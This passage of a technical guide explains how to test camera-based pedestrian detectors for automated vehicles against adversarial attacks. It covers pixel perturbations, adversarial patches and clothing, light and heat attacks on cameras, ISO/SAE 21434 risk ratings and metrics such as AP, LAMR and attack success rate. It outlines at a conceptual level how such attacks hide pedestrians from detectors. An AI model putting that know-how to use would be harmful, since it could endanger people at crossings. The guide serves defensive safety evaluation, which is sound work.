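# Testing pedestrian detectors under adversarial attack and setting an acceptance value for the loss of performance

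## Pedestrian detectors, adversarial attacks and safety arguments

A pedestrian detector is a program that takes a camera image and returns a rectangle, or bounding box, around each person in it. Almost all current detectors are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (weights) that a developer sets by training on images with the correct boxes marked. Automated vehicles use these detectors to detect people in their path. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the detector's input that makes it err, for example a faint alteration of the pixels or a printed pattern on a jacket. Anyone approving a detector for the road therefore needs to know how many more pedestrians it misses under attack, how many misses are acceptable, and why both figures should be trusted.

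*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) considers a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in a British town, in daylight and changing weather. A camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, each 1,280 by 960 pixels. The detector draws boxes on the images, and other components use the boxes to decide whether to brake. The vehicle as a whole is required to stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. In two example images from the same crossing, the detector found everybody in one but missed several people in the other, with no attacker involved. An encounter is one approach of the car to one pedestrian, and it lasts for many frames.

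### What happens to one frame

Most detectors process a frame in four steps. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) sets out these steps to find where detectors miss objects. The first layers of the network turn the pixels into grids of numbers that record visual patterns. The detector then proposes regions that might contain an object. Some designs filter these regions early. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, keeps 1,000 proposals for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, keeps all 163,206 boxes in its dense grid and filters them in later steps.

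In the third step one component adjusts the edges of each proposed box while another gives the box a score for every class the detector knows, such as pedestrian or car, and for "background". Many boxes now cover the same person, so the fourth step removes duplicates. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, goes down the list from the highest score and deletes any box that heavily overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same class. The detector reports the surviving boxes whose score exceeds the confidence threshold. (Some programs apply the threshold before they remove duplicates. The result is the same, since only a higher-scoring box can delete another.)

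Newer designs can skip the fourth step, duplicate removal. YOLO26, described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), is trained to give each object a single box and outputs at most 300 boxes per image. It keeps a conventional branch with duplicate removal for users who want slightly higher accuracy.

### Found and missed pedestrians

An evaluator scores a detector by comparing its boxes with the true ones. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes fit, as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box sits 20 pixels to the right, the IoU drops to 0.33. A box usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, which here allows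 a sideways error of up to one third of the box's width.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, use the standard matching rule. It takes the reported boxes in order of score and matches each to the true box that it overlaps most, provided the IoU reaches 0.5. A matched box is a true positive. A box with no match, or a second box on the same person, is a false positive, and a person left without a box is a false negative. Here is an invented frame from the crossing, with six pedestrians and a confidence threshold of 0.5:

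| Pedestrian | Class of the box | Score for that class | IoU | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman on the crossing | pedestrian | 0.93 | 0.81 | found |
| Man on the crossing | pedestrian | 0.88 | 0.74 | found |
| Child at the kerb | pedestrian | 0.71 | 0.66 | found |
| Man half behind a van | pedestrian | 0.34 | 0.70 | missed |
| Woman pushing a bicycle | cyclist | 0.64 | 0.77 | missed |
| Man at the far kerb | pedestrian | 0.62 | 0.38 | missed |

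The detector also puts a pedestrian box on a litter bin, with a score of 0.55, so it reports five pedestrian boxes, three of them correct. Precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, is 3/5 or 60%. Recall, the share of pedestrians found, is 3/6 or 50%, and the miss rate, the share not found, is also 50%. The misplaced box at the far kerb counts as a false positive, and the man there still counts as missed. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.75 increases precision to 100% but lowers recall to 33%. Average precision, a common benchmark figure, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds.

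### Three ways to lose a pedestrian

The three misses in the table have different causes. The detector placed a box correctly around the man behind the van but gave it too low a score. It also placed a box correctly around the woman with the bicycle but gave it the wrong class. Both are classification failures, because the detector found the right region and misclassified it, counting "background" as a class. For the man at the far kerb, the detector gave the box the right class but put it in the wrong place, which appears to be a localisation failure.

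That last label can mislead. *TIDE* (2020), a widely used toolbox, sorts errors by looking at the detector's output. Miller and colleagues instead traced each miss to the component that caused it, using two detectors on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. The classifier caused 77.5% of misses in Faster R-CNN and 94% in RetinaNet, while the component that adjusts the edges of boxes caused at most 2.5%. By *TIDE*'s sorting, around 40% of the misses involved a badly placed box, but the classifier caused most of these too. The most common cause across all misses was that the classifier mistook every well-placed box for background. In about 7% of misses, a well-placed box had a sufficient score for the right class, but duplicate removal deleted it because a badly placed box scored higher. An evaluator who wants to attribute misses correctly therefore needs the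 boxes from before duplicate removal.

Miller's figures come from ordinary images, and an attack can change the mix of failure types. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, digitally placed an adversarial patch on the chests of people in photographs. They counted losses only among people whom the model still located when a plain grey square replaced the patch. YOLO11s, a small conventional detector, lost 78.3% of them, nearly all because it returned no person box (72.8 of the 78.3 percentage points). On street scenes filmed from a moving vehicle, Grounding DINO Tiny, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names, lost 62.1%, but only 8.8 percentage points were cases with no box. In the rest, it put a box on the patch or somewhere else. An evaluation that counted only classification failures would have recorded about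 one seventh of that loss. The safe practice is to count every miss and then report how many were of each type.

Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because the rest of the system can recognise a missing box as a failure. This holds when the system already knows that a person is present. At a crossing it does not know this, and it receives the same empty list whether the detector has missed the pedestrian or the road is empty.

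### How small changes add up

A simple linear detector would multiply each input value in a box by a weight, add up the products, and use the logistic function to convert the sum to a pedestrian score between 0 and 1. A box of 40 by 100 pixels in three colours has 12,000 input values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, which nobody would notice. In this example, the weights have an average size of 0.05, and the sum for a particular pedestrian is 1.4, which gives a score of 0.80.

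The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by one step and raises every value that has a negative weight by one step. Each change reduces the sum by 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.0002 on average. Together, the 12,000 changes reduce it by 2.4, to −1.0, and the score drops to 0.27. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the pedestrian. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. If all the weights were equal in magnitude, random changes would typically shift the sum by about 0.02, and the score would stay at 0.80.

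Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of n input values can change by at most ε and the weights have an average size m, the sum can move by up to εmn. The effect therefore grows with the size of the input while each change stays tiny. A neural network has no fixed weight between a pixel and the score, but its gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each input value. An attacker who holds the model's weights (a white-box attacker) can compute the gradient and move every value by ε in the harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 to change the class that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph.

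The linear account is only a first approximation for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the exact output of networks between an image and its attacked version, and found that the output bends more often in that direction than in random ones. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), researchers had not agreed on why these perturbations work. The bends matter more for testing than that disagreement, because a gradient computed at the original image can point the wrong way a short distance from it, so an attack that takes one large step may understate the loss of performance. Detectors are also harder to attack because many boxes cover each person, and if the attack suppresses only the best one, the next best takes its place. Liang and colleagues therefore trained their patches against conventional detectors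 to lower the highest person score among all proposals.

Attacks take two main forms. The first changes pixels across the whole image but limits the change to each one. The second, the adversarial patch, covers one region of the scene and may use any colours there. In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, the patch was a square with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. On the 40-by-100 box, that is 20 by 20 pixels, or a tenth of the area. In the linear example, such a patch contains 1,200 values, and changing each by 0.5 on average shifts the sum by 30, more than twelve times as far as the invisible change did. Much of that advantage may disappear in practice, because a printed patch has to remain effective despite printing errors, folds in the cloth and changes in viewpoint. Liang and colleagues allowed for rotation and brightness in training but did not print their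 patches. The attack budget is the set of limits on an attacker, such as ε, the size of the patch and access to the weights.

### Degradation, the confidence threshold and the acceptance value

The clean miss rate is the share of pedestrians missed without an attack, and the attacked miss rate is the share missed under a stated attack. Degradation is the change from clean to attacked performance. It can be measured in absolute or relative terms, and the two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose detector A finds 95% of pedestrians on clean images and 80% under attack, while detector B finds 60% and 50%. In absolute terms, A loses 15 percentage points and B loses 10, so B looks more robust. In relative terms, A loses 15.8% of its clean performance and B loses 16.7%, so A looks more robust. Neither measure shows that B misses half of all pedestrians under attack while A misses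 one fifth, so a limit on degradation alone can favor a detector that already performs poorly on clean images.

The acceptance value is the limit, set in the test plan before testing, that performance under attack must meet for the detector to be accepted. Engineers often call it a "threshold", so it is easily confused with the confidence threshold, a setting that the detector applies to every box in every frame. The acceptance value is applied only once, to the test result.

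A detector's miss rate can depend heavily on its confidence threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors, without any attack, on 194,909 pedestrians filmed in European cities. With the same weights and images, YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, missed 5.9% of pedestrians at a threshold of 0, 19.8% at 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose only from 1.2% to 10.8% over the same range. A developer could therefore bring a failing detector under its acceptance value by lowering the confidence threshold.

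Setting a detector to miss fewer pedestrians causes more false alarms. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, set the confidence threshold of each of 44 trained detectors where it missed the fewest clearly visible pedestrians close to the car. Even the best of the 44 then produced 0.48 "ghost" detections (boxes unrelated to any pedestrian) per image. At 30 images a second, that would be about 14 ghosts every second. The threshold chosen this way also varied widely between training runs of the same design. The evaluator therefore has to fix the confidence threshold for each trained detector, at the value the car will use, before measuring anything under attack.

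### What a safety argument is

A safety argument is a structured set of claims, each backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The argument and its evidence together form a safety case, which regulators in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top. They divide that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test result or an analysis to support it, and they write assumptions beside the claims that depend on them. The main claim includes the setting because the same detector with the same miss rate may be acceptable in a car that drives slowly around a depot but not in one that drives through a town.

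A safety argument can treat an adversarial attack as the start of a chain of causes. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, follow the automotive standard ISO 21448 and give the example of a patch that makes a network miss a stop sign. The patch is the triggering condition. It exposes a weakness they call brittleness, meaning that a small change to the input can cause a large change in the output. Because the network misses the sign, the car may fail to stop. The same chain applies when a network misses a pedestrian at a crossing.

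To argue that this chain can be broken, a developer might claim that the detector is robust to patches of a stated size. This robustness has to be measured, because nothing in a network's design guarantees it. The claim also needs an acceptance value, since nobody can judge a miss rate of 20% under attack without working out what the car can tolerate. The developer then has to justify both numbers. The measurement is weak evidence if the attack was weak or the test images were easy, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that average figures from a test set full of large, unobstructed objects are an unreliable guide to performance on the road. An acceptance value chosen after seeing the results is hard to justify too. When Gauerhof and colleagues checked their own crossing detector, nobody had tested the classifier with adversarial attacks, and they gave this as one reason for marking a requirement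 on system failures as not satisfied.

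## Deciding which attacks the evaluation must cover

To test whether a detector is "robust to attack", the evaluator must first specify the attack by fixing four things: what the attacker wants the detector to do (the goal), what the attacker knows about the detector, how the attack reaches it (the channel), and the attack budget. A detector can pass under one set of choices and fail under another, so these choices belong in the test plan.

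All four concern the input to a finished detector. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) also lists the training data and the model itself as places to attack. An attacker who poisons the training images or alters the weights produces a different detector, and protecting against that belongs to the security of the development process.

### Goal and knowledge

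An attacker can try to hide a pedestrian, relabel one or invent one. Hiding and relabelling raise the attacked miss rate. Inventing a pedestrian adds false positives without changing the miss rate, but it can still cause a crash if the car brakes hard in response and another vehicle runs into it. Gupta and Passerone describe attackers who show fake pedestrians on electronic displays, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes infrared laser patterns, invisible to people, that make a camera system report objects.

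Some attacks fit none of these goals. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to confuse stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views. With one commercial camera, an obstacle could appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. Under this attack, a detector could draw an accurate box around a pedestrian and the car could still brake too late, but the miss rate would not show this failure.

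An attacker may know everything about the detector or almost nothing. A white-box attacker has the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the pattern on a different detector and relies on it working on the target too. In a query attack, the attacker feeds images to the target and sees only its output. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed patches by querying the detector. They scored many candidate patterns by the detector's confidence and repeatedly moved the candidates towards the best ones, without using gradients.

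These categories can overlap. The attacker in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) has full knowledge of one detector when making the patch, but expects the patch to work on unknown detectors too. For vehicles, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) justifies the white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker can closely approximate the model by reverse engineering the car. White-box testing is also practical because an attacker with the model's weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so a well-run test covers the weaker attackers as well.

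### What each channel allows

**Pixels inside the system.** This attacker has already broken into the car's computer or reached its wiring. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes an intruder who knows the whole model and can insert code between the sensors and the detector. Such an intruder can hide or relabel any pedestrian, or add false ones, in any frame. A sensor can also arrive already compromised. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), malicious code inside a LiDAR unit (a laser sensor that measures distance) removed an obstacle from the data and caused an avoidable collision, although the vehicle's cameras were working normally.

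**Printed clothing and posters.** Anyone can wear a jacket or put up a poster, and neither requires access to the car. Early attacks used a single square patch on the chest. More recent ones cover the whole garment, and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes how a repeating pattern is printed on cloth and tailored into clothes. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, built a pattern from small tiles that looks like ordinary camouflage, then made the clothes and tested them at various distances and angles and against various backgrounds. Clothing of this kind can hide or relabel its wearer. (How often it succeeds is a matter for the measurements later on.)

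A person may have no intention of deceiving a car and still wear a jacket that makes cars less likely to stop. The attacker in the 2025 work on optimised clusters, for example, wants to evade a surveillance camera but may later cross a road in the same jacket.

**Light aimed at the camera.** In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) targeted cameras that merge several exposures into one image. A pulsing lamp adds different amounts of light to each exposure, and the merged image can come out too dark, too bright or streaked. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera but no knowledge of the detector. In a trial with a parked car, a lamp 3 metres in front of the camera produced glare and a dark horizontal band around a pedestrian. Domeke and colleagues measured the damage to the image, so it is unknown whether a detector would have missed the person. Distance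 and daylight both weaken the attack. On one phone camera, the median brightness change fell from 60.6 units at 2 metres to 12.6 at 8 metres. In a separate test on the same phone, the lamp brightened the image by 60.4 units in darkness but darkened it by about 6 under dim indoor lighting.

**Heat attacks** matter only for cars with thermal cameras, which help to find pedestrians at night. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026), a survey, describes an attacker who must be near the sensor or in its view but needs no access to the vehicle. The attack can use a fixed heat source at the roadside, or hot or cold patches on clothing that move with the wearer. One team cited in the survey used a board of light bulbs costing about $5 to cut a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5%. The attack in *The Heat is On* exploits the way thermal cameras rescale temperatures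 to produce a usable image, which lets one hot object change how everything else appears. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, it caused detectors to miss up to 100% of pedestrians and created false obstacles with a 91% success rate.

### Rating feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434

An evaluator cannot test every combination of goal, knowledge and channel, but can choose among them using the threat analysis and risk assessment in ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard. The evaluator lists the ways an attacker could cause harm, rates the impact of each from negligible to severe, and rates the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high, where high means that the attack takes little effort. The two ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5.

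The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three example methods, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares. The simplest is based only on the attacker's route, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical access rates very low. The second uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scale for software flaws. It also rates every physical attack very low, since such an attack can score at most 0.91 and the very low band extends to 1.05. Neither method suits a patterned jacket, because the jacket is a physical object but its wearer never needs to touch the car.

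The third method, based on attack potential, adds up points for five kinds of effort. An attack with 0 to 13 points has high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table scores a pixel attack inside the camera link and a patterned jacket. For the camera link, the ratings for expertise, equipment and access draw on *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on vehicle cameras. One attack in the review inserted false image data between the camera and the computer, and required a group of experts, several pieces of custom-built equipment and access within 10 centimetres. The other entries are assumptions for this example.

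| Factor | Pixel attack in the camera link | Jacket designed using the car's own detector | Same jacket bought ready-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | up to six months: 17 | up to one month: 4 | up to one day: 0 |
| Expertise | several experts: 8 | expert: 6 | layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | confidential: 7 | confidential: 7 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | difficult: 10 | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
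| Equipment | several custom-built devices: 9 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 51 | 18 | 1 |
| Feasibility | very low | medium | high |

The camera link's feasibility is very low whatever is assumed about time and knowledge, because expertise, access and equipment alone add up to 27 points. The jacket's rating depends on who the attacker is. Its designer needs skill and the weights of the car's detector, but a buyer needs only the jacket. If a pattern designed on a public detector also worked on the car, the designer's total would drop to 11, and that path would rate high too. When several paths lead to the same harm, the standard's example is to use the highest rating. A missed pedestrian can die, so the impact is severe, and the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 5 for the jacket and 2 for the camera link.

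Published ratings differ for the same reason. Of six attacks that used printed images, stickers or objects, Kühr and colleagues rated four as low risk and two as medium, partly because most of them required knowledge of the system. Breier and Hou argue that analysts should usually base the rating on a follower, who copies a known attack, because a car may stay on the road for more than a decade. In one of their examples, an attack that disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse scores 27 points (very low) for the first attacker and 11 (high) for a follower with unlimited access. The knowledge an attack requires can matter just as much. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two attacks on a car's internal network. The version that works without confidential design data scores 13 points lower, which changes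 the rating from low to high.

Light attacks deserve more attention than they get in detector testing. Kühr and colleagues rated five physical-world attacks as high risk. All five used lamps, lasers or projectors, and none required knowledge of the system.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied the standard to the neural networks themselves. They combined its threat analysis with the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, and examined five weaknesses: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. Adversarial attacks fall under lack of robustness. They rated a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road as high impact, medium feasibility and high risk, and gave the same ratings to a crafted object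 placed in the scene. They rated the feasibility of poisoning training images as high.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based these ratings on their own judgment, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. They rated the sticker as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle that carries it. An attacker who wears the pattern does not face that obstacle, so an evaluator should not copy the rating to a jacket.

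Feasibility measures the effort an attack takes, not whether it works. ud din and Ahmed found that attacks with very different chances of detection received the same risk value. A jacket that anyone can buy may have no effect on a particular detector. The rating is therefore a reason to test the jacket, but only the test can show how many pedestrians the detector loses. The rating also doesn't show how many such jackets are on the street, which matters later for setting the acceptance value.

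### The dispute over pixel-norm attacks

Much of the research on robustness uses whole-image attacks, called pixel-norm attacks because a norm limits the size of the change. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that makes the detector err on x + δ while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the earlier linear example, the attacker changed 12,000 values by 0.004 each, so the L∞ norm is 0.004 and the L2 norm is 0.004 × √12,000, or about 0.44. If the 20-by-20-pixel patch changes each of its 1,200 values by 0.5, the L∞ norm is 0.5 and the L2 norm is about 17.

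Critics object that such attacks have little relevance to a car on the road. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out that changing pixel values requires hacking into the camera system. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) calls changes to the image data often unrealistic or highly improbable, and contrasts them with physical attacks, which scale well. The very low rating for the camera link supports this view. The limit ε is also a problem, because an intruder who controls the image stream has little reason to respect it and could substitute a picture of an empty road.

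The objection has exceptions. Kühr and colleagues gave a risk value of 4 to one attack on processed images, because an expert could carry it out remotely without knowing the system. Feasibility therefore depends on how well a particular car protects its software.

Defenders find these attacks useful for measurement. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) uses them because they are well defined for evaluation. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), digital attacks search for a model's corner cases under ideal conditions that stay the same between design and evaluation, whereas a printer and a camera both alter a physical pattern. An evaluator can therefore run the same pixel attack on thousands of stored images to compare two versions of a detector and check whether retraining has made it more vulnerable.

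That is a good reason to run the attack, but the result cannot be used to predict how the detector will perform on the street. In the example, the patch's L2 norm is about 40 times that of the pixel change, so a detector that withstands the pixel change may still fail against the patch. A printed jacket may also fail to fool a detector that is vulnerable to the pixel change, because cloth cannot reproduce such a precise alteration. The result is a worst case only for changes within ε, and only if the attack is strong enough to find the worst one.

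Physical attacks on single images also have limits. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that an attack may succeed in one frame and fail in another, giving the car a chance to correct itself. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, finds that static benchmarks rarely capture the effects on a whole system. The evidence supports using pixel-norm attacks as a diagnostic and basing the acceptance decision on attacks that somebody could carry out at the crossing.

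### A model statement of scope

Each channel needs its own statement because the tests differ. An evaluator can start by adding a jacket pattern to stored images, but the pulsed-light attack acts while the camera is forming the image, so it has to be tested on the real camera. The following statement covers clothing attacks on the crossing detector, with illustrative figures.

The evaluation covers attempts to make the detector miss a pedestrian on or approaching the crossing, whether by lowering the confidence score, changing the class or moving the bounding box. The attacker can use only a pattern printed on a jacket that the pedestrian wears. The attacker has the detector's weights while designing the pattern and cannot change the pattern afterwards. It may cover the entire jacket in any colours that a commercial fabric printer can reproduce, and the attacker may use up to 500 hours on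 one graphics processor to design it. The operating conditions are daylight, dry or wet weather, a car travelling at up to 30 miles per hour, and pedestrians 5 to 50 metres from the camera and facing in any direction. The detector uses the same weights, image size and confidence threshold as in the production car. As a diagnostic with no acceptance value, the developer also reports the miss rate when an attacker changes each pixel value by up to 4/255. Separate analyses cover posters, light aimed at the camera, attacks that make the detector report pedestrians who are not there, and tampering with the camera link or the training data.

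## Choosing what to count

Once the attack is specified, the evaluator must choose how to measure the loss of performance. The same attacked images can give a loss of 33%, 50% or 55%, depending on which pedestrians are counted and what qualifies as a detection. Published studies use at least six different measures, and each leaves something out.

### Average precision

To calculate average precision (AP), the evaluator sorts all boxes of one class by score and works down the list, recalculating precision P and recall R after each box. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

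AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

In practice this is a sum. Each time recall rises, the evaluator multiplies the rise by the highest precision reached at that recall or beyond. Benchmarks differ in the details, as Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, set out. The driving benchmark KITTI averages precision at 11 fixed recall values, while Waymo's uses every step of the curve, so figures from the two are not strictly comparable. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all N classes:

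mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_N) / N

In the invented frame with six pedestrians from the start, the pedestrian boxes in order of score are three correct ones (0.93, 0.88 and 0.71), the misplaced one at the far kerb (0.62), the litter bin (0.55) and the man behind the van (0.34). Precision is 1 until recall reaches 3/6, and 4/6 when the man behind the van raises recall to 4/6. AP is therefore 3/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 4/6, or 61%, but at the confidence threshold of 0.5 the detector finds only half of the pedestrians. AP counts the box for the man behind the van, although its score is below the threshold and the rest of the car never receives it.

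AP thus does not show how the detector performs at the setting the car uses. mAP averages AP over all classes, so it can also understate a loss on pedestrians. If an attack cuts AP for pedestrians from 80% to 20% and leaves cars and cyclists at 80%, mAP falls only from 80% to 60%. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting AP for the person class alone.

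### Miss rates and false alarms

At a fixed confidence threshold c, two figures describe what the car receives:

recall(c) = TP(c) / (TP(c) + FN(c))

FPPI(c) = FP(c) / N

TP, FN and FP are the numbers of true positives, false negatives and false positives. N is now the number of images, and FPPI means false positives per image. The invented frame has an FPPI of 2. This pair of measures does not show how quickly performance would change at a slightly different threshold, and it gives a pedestrian 80 metres away the same weight as one just in front of the car.

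Pedestrian benchmarks usually combine several thresholds in the log-average miss rate (LAMR). *SecMLOps* (2026) calls it the most popular figure for pedestrian detection and explains that driving applications prefer it to mAP because they need an upper limit on false positives per image. The evaluator takes nine false-alarm rates f, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image. For each f, the evaluator finds the threshold c_f that comes closest to that rate without exceeding it, and then takes the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

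LAMR = exp[ (1/9) × Σ ln MR(c_f) ]

However, LAMR averages miss rates at nine thresholds, while a car runs at only one. Clean and attacked LAMR can also use different thresholds. If the evaluator recalculates LAMR on attacked images, the false alarms in those images determine the nine thresholds. An attack that adds false boxes raises the thresholds, so the miss rate rises even for people whose scores the attack didn't change.

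### Class accuracy on matched boxes

Someone asked how far "classification" falls under attack might calculate class accuracy. The evaluator matches boxes to pedestrians by overlap alone, ignoring the class, and counts how many of the matched boxes have the right one:

class accuracy = pedestrians with a matched box of class "pedestrian" / pedestrians with a matched box of any class

In the invented frame, four people have a well-placed box above the confidence threshold. Three of these boxes are labelled "pedestrian" and one "cyclist", so class accuracy is 75%. The man behind the van and the man at the far kerb have no such box, so they are not counted. If an attack removes the box around the woman with the bicycle, class accuracy rises to 100%, because hers was the only wrong label. Class accuracy would also be 100% if an attack hid everyone except the woman on the crossing.

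The figure is useful for diagnosis because it isolates attacks that relabel people. It cannot measure the loss of performance, because most attacks on conventional detectors remove the bounding box instead of changing its label.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pedestrians found without the attack that are lost with it:

ASR = 1 − (pedestrians found both with and without the attack / pedestrians found without it)

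This is relative degradation counted person by person, so it can likewise flatter a detector that already misses many people on clean images.

The count also depends on how researchers decide which boxes are correct. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, follow earlier attack studies in treating the detector's own boxes on the clean image as the correct answer. This saves labelling, but it counts any false alarm on the clean image as a pedestrian. In the invented frame, an attack that removed the box on the litter bin would count as a success. For a safety evaluation, people have to mark the true boxes.

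### When one box breaks into several

Cao and colleagues also identified two situations in which mAP and ASR exaggerate the damage done by a patch attack. In one, the patch breaks a person's box into several smaller ones, perhaps one on the head and another on the legs. None of them reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, so the person counts as missed and each smaller box counts as a false positive. In the other, a single box covers only part of the person, such as the upper body. In both, the detector still reports a person where one is standing, and Cao and colleagues argue that the car would slow down or stop.

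AP can be badly misleading here, as the invented frame shows. Suppose the attack replaces the box around the woman on the crossing with two boxes, each covering 40% of the original and scoring 0.80 and 0.70. They do not overlap, so duplicate removal keeps both, and AP falls from 61% to 35%. If the attack instead removes her box without replacing it, AP falls only to 43%. Measured by AP, the first attack is more harmful, even though it still leaves two boxes to warn of someone in front of the car.

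Measurements show the same distortion. In one comparison, an evaluator who chose the strongest attack by mAP would have chosen the wrong one. Cao and colleagues tested patches designed on YOLO v2 against Faster R-CNN and averaged the results over eight sets of images. A patch from an earlier attack, T-SEA, reduced mAP to 53.4%, compared with 82.5% for a patch of random noise. But it completely hid at least one person in 26.0% of images, hardly more than the 23.1% for random noise. A patch from an older T-shirt attack reduced mAP only to 62.9% but completely hid at least one person in 44.9% of images.

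Even so, researchers continue to evaluate patch attacks with mAP. Cao and colleagues list nine earlier attacks, eight of which their designers evaluated with mAP, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still uses it as the main indicator.

The replacement that Cao and colleagues propose is the practical attack success rate (PASR). They count a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true box at all, meaning that the IoU with every predicted box is 0. They count an image as successfully attacked if at least one pedestrian in it is hidden:

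PASR = images with at least one hidden pedestrian / images in which the detector found a person before the attack

PASR counts the images in which at least one wearer is hidden, because one missed pedestrian is enough for a collision. That is a fair reason, but counting images makes PASR depend on how crowded they are. If a patch hides each wearer with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, PASR is 10% for images with one person and 41% for images with five. This may explain why the random patch on Faster R-CNN has a PASR of 23.1% but an ASR of 17.0%, although PASR has the stricter test for each person. PASR also doesn't control for the effect of covering part of the body, which any patch does.

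The rule that any overlap counts as detection is harder to defend. In a crowd, a neighbour's box can overlap the true box of a person the detector has missed. The rule also accepts boxes that cover only part of a person. If the car estimates distance from the height of the box, a box half as tall as the person doubles the estimated distance.

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, go to the opposite extreme and call a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the whole of the true one. A box with an IoU above 0.5 can leave out an arm or a leg, and a car that plans its path without a safety margin may treat that space as free. A box that contains the pedestrian but is far too large has a low IoU and counts as a miss under the 0.5 threshold, even though a car that stays outside the box cannot hit the person. To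 meet their criterion, they enlarge every predicted box by ratios learned from the training images, which in their example are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.

PASR and full containment make different assumptions about the rest of the car, and neither assumption follows from the detector's output. An evaluator can keep the usual IoU limit of 0.5 for the main count and report separately how many of the lost pedestrians still have a person box overlapping them. The developer may subtract these pedestrians from the main count only after showing that the car brakes in time when it has only such a box to act on.

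### Separating the pattern from the cloth

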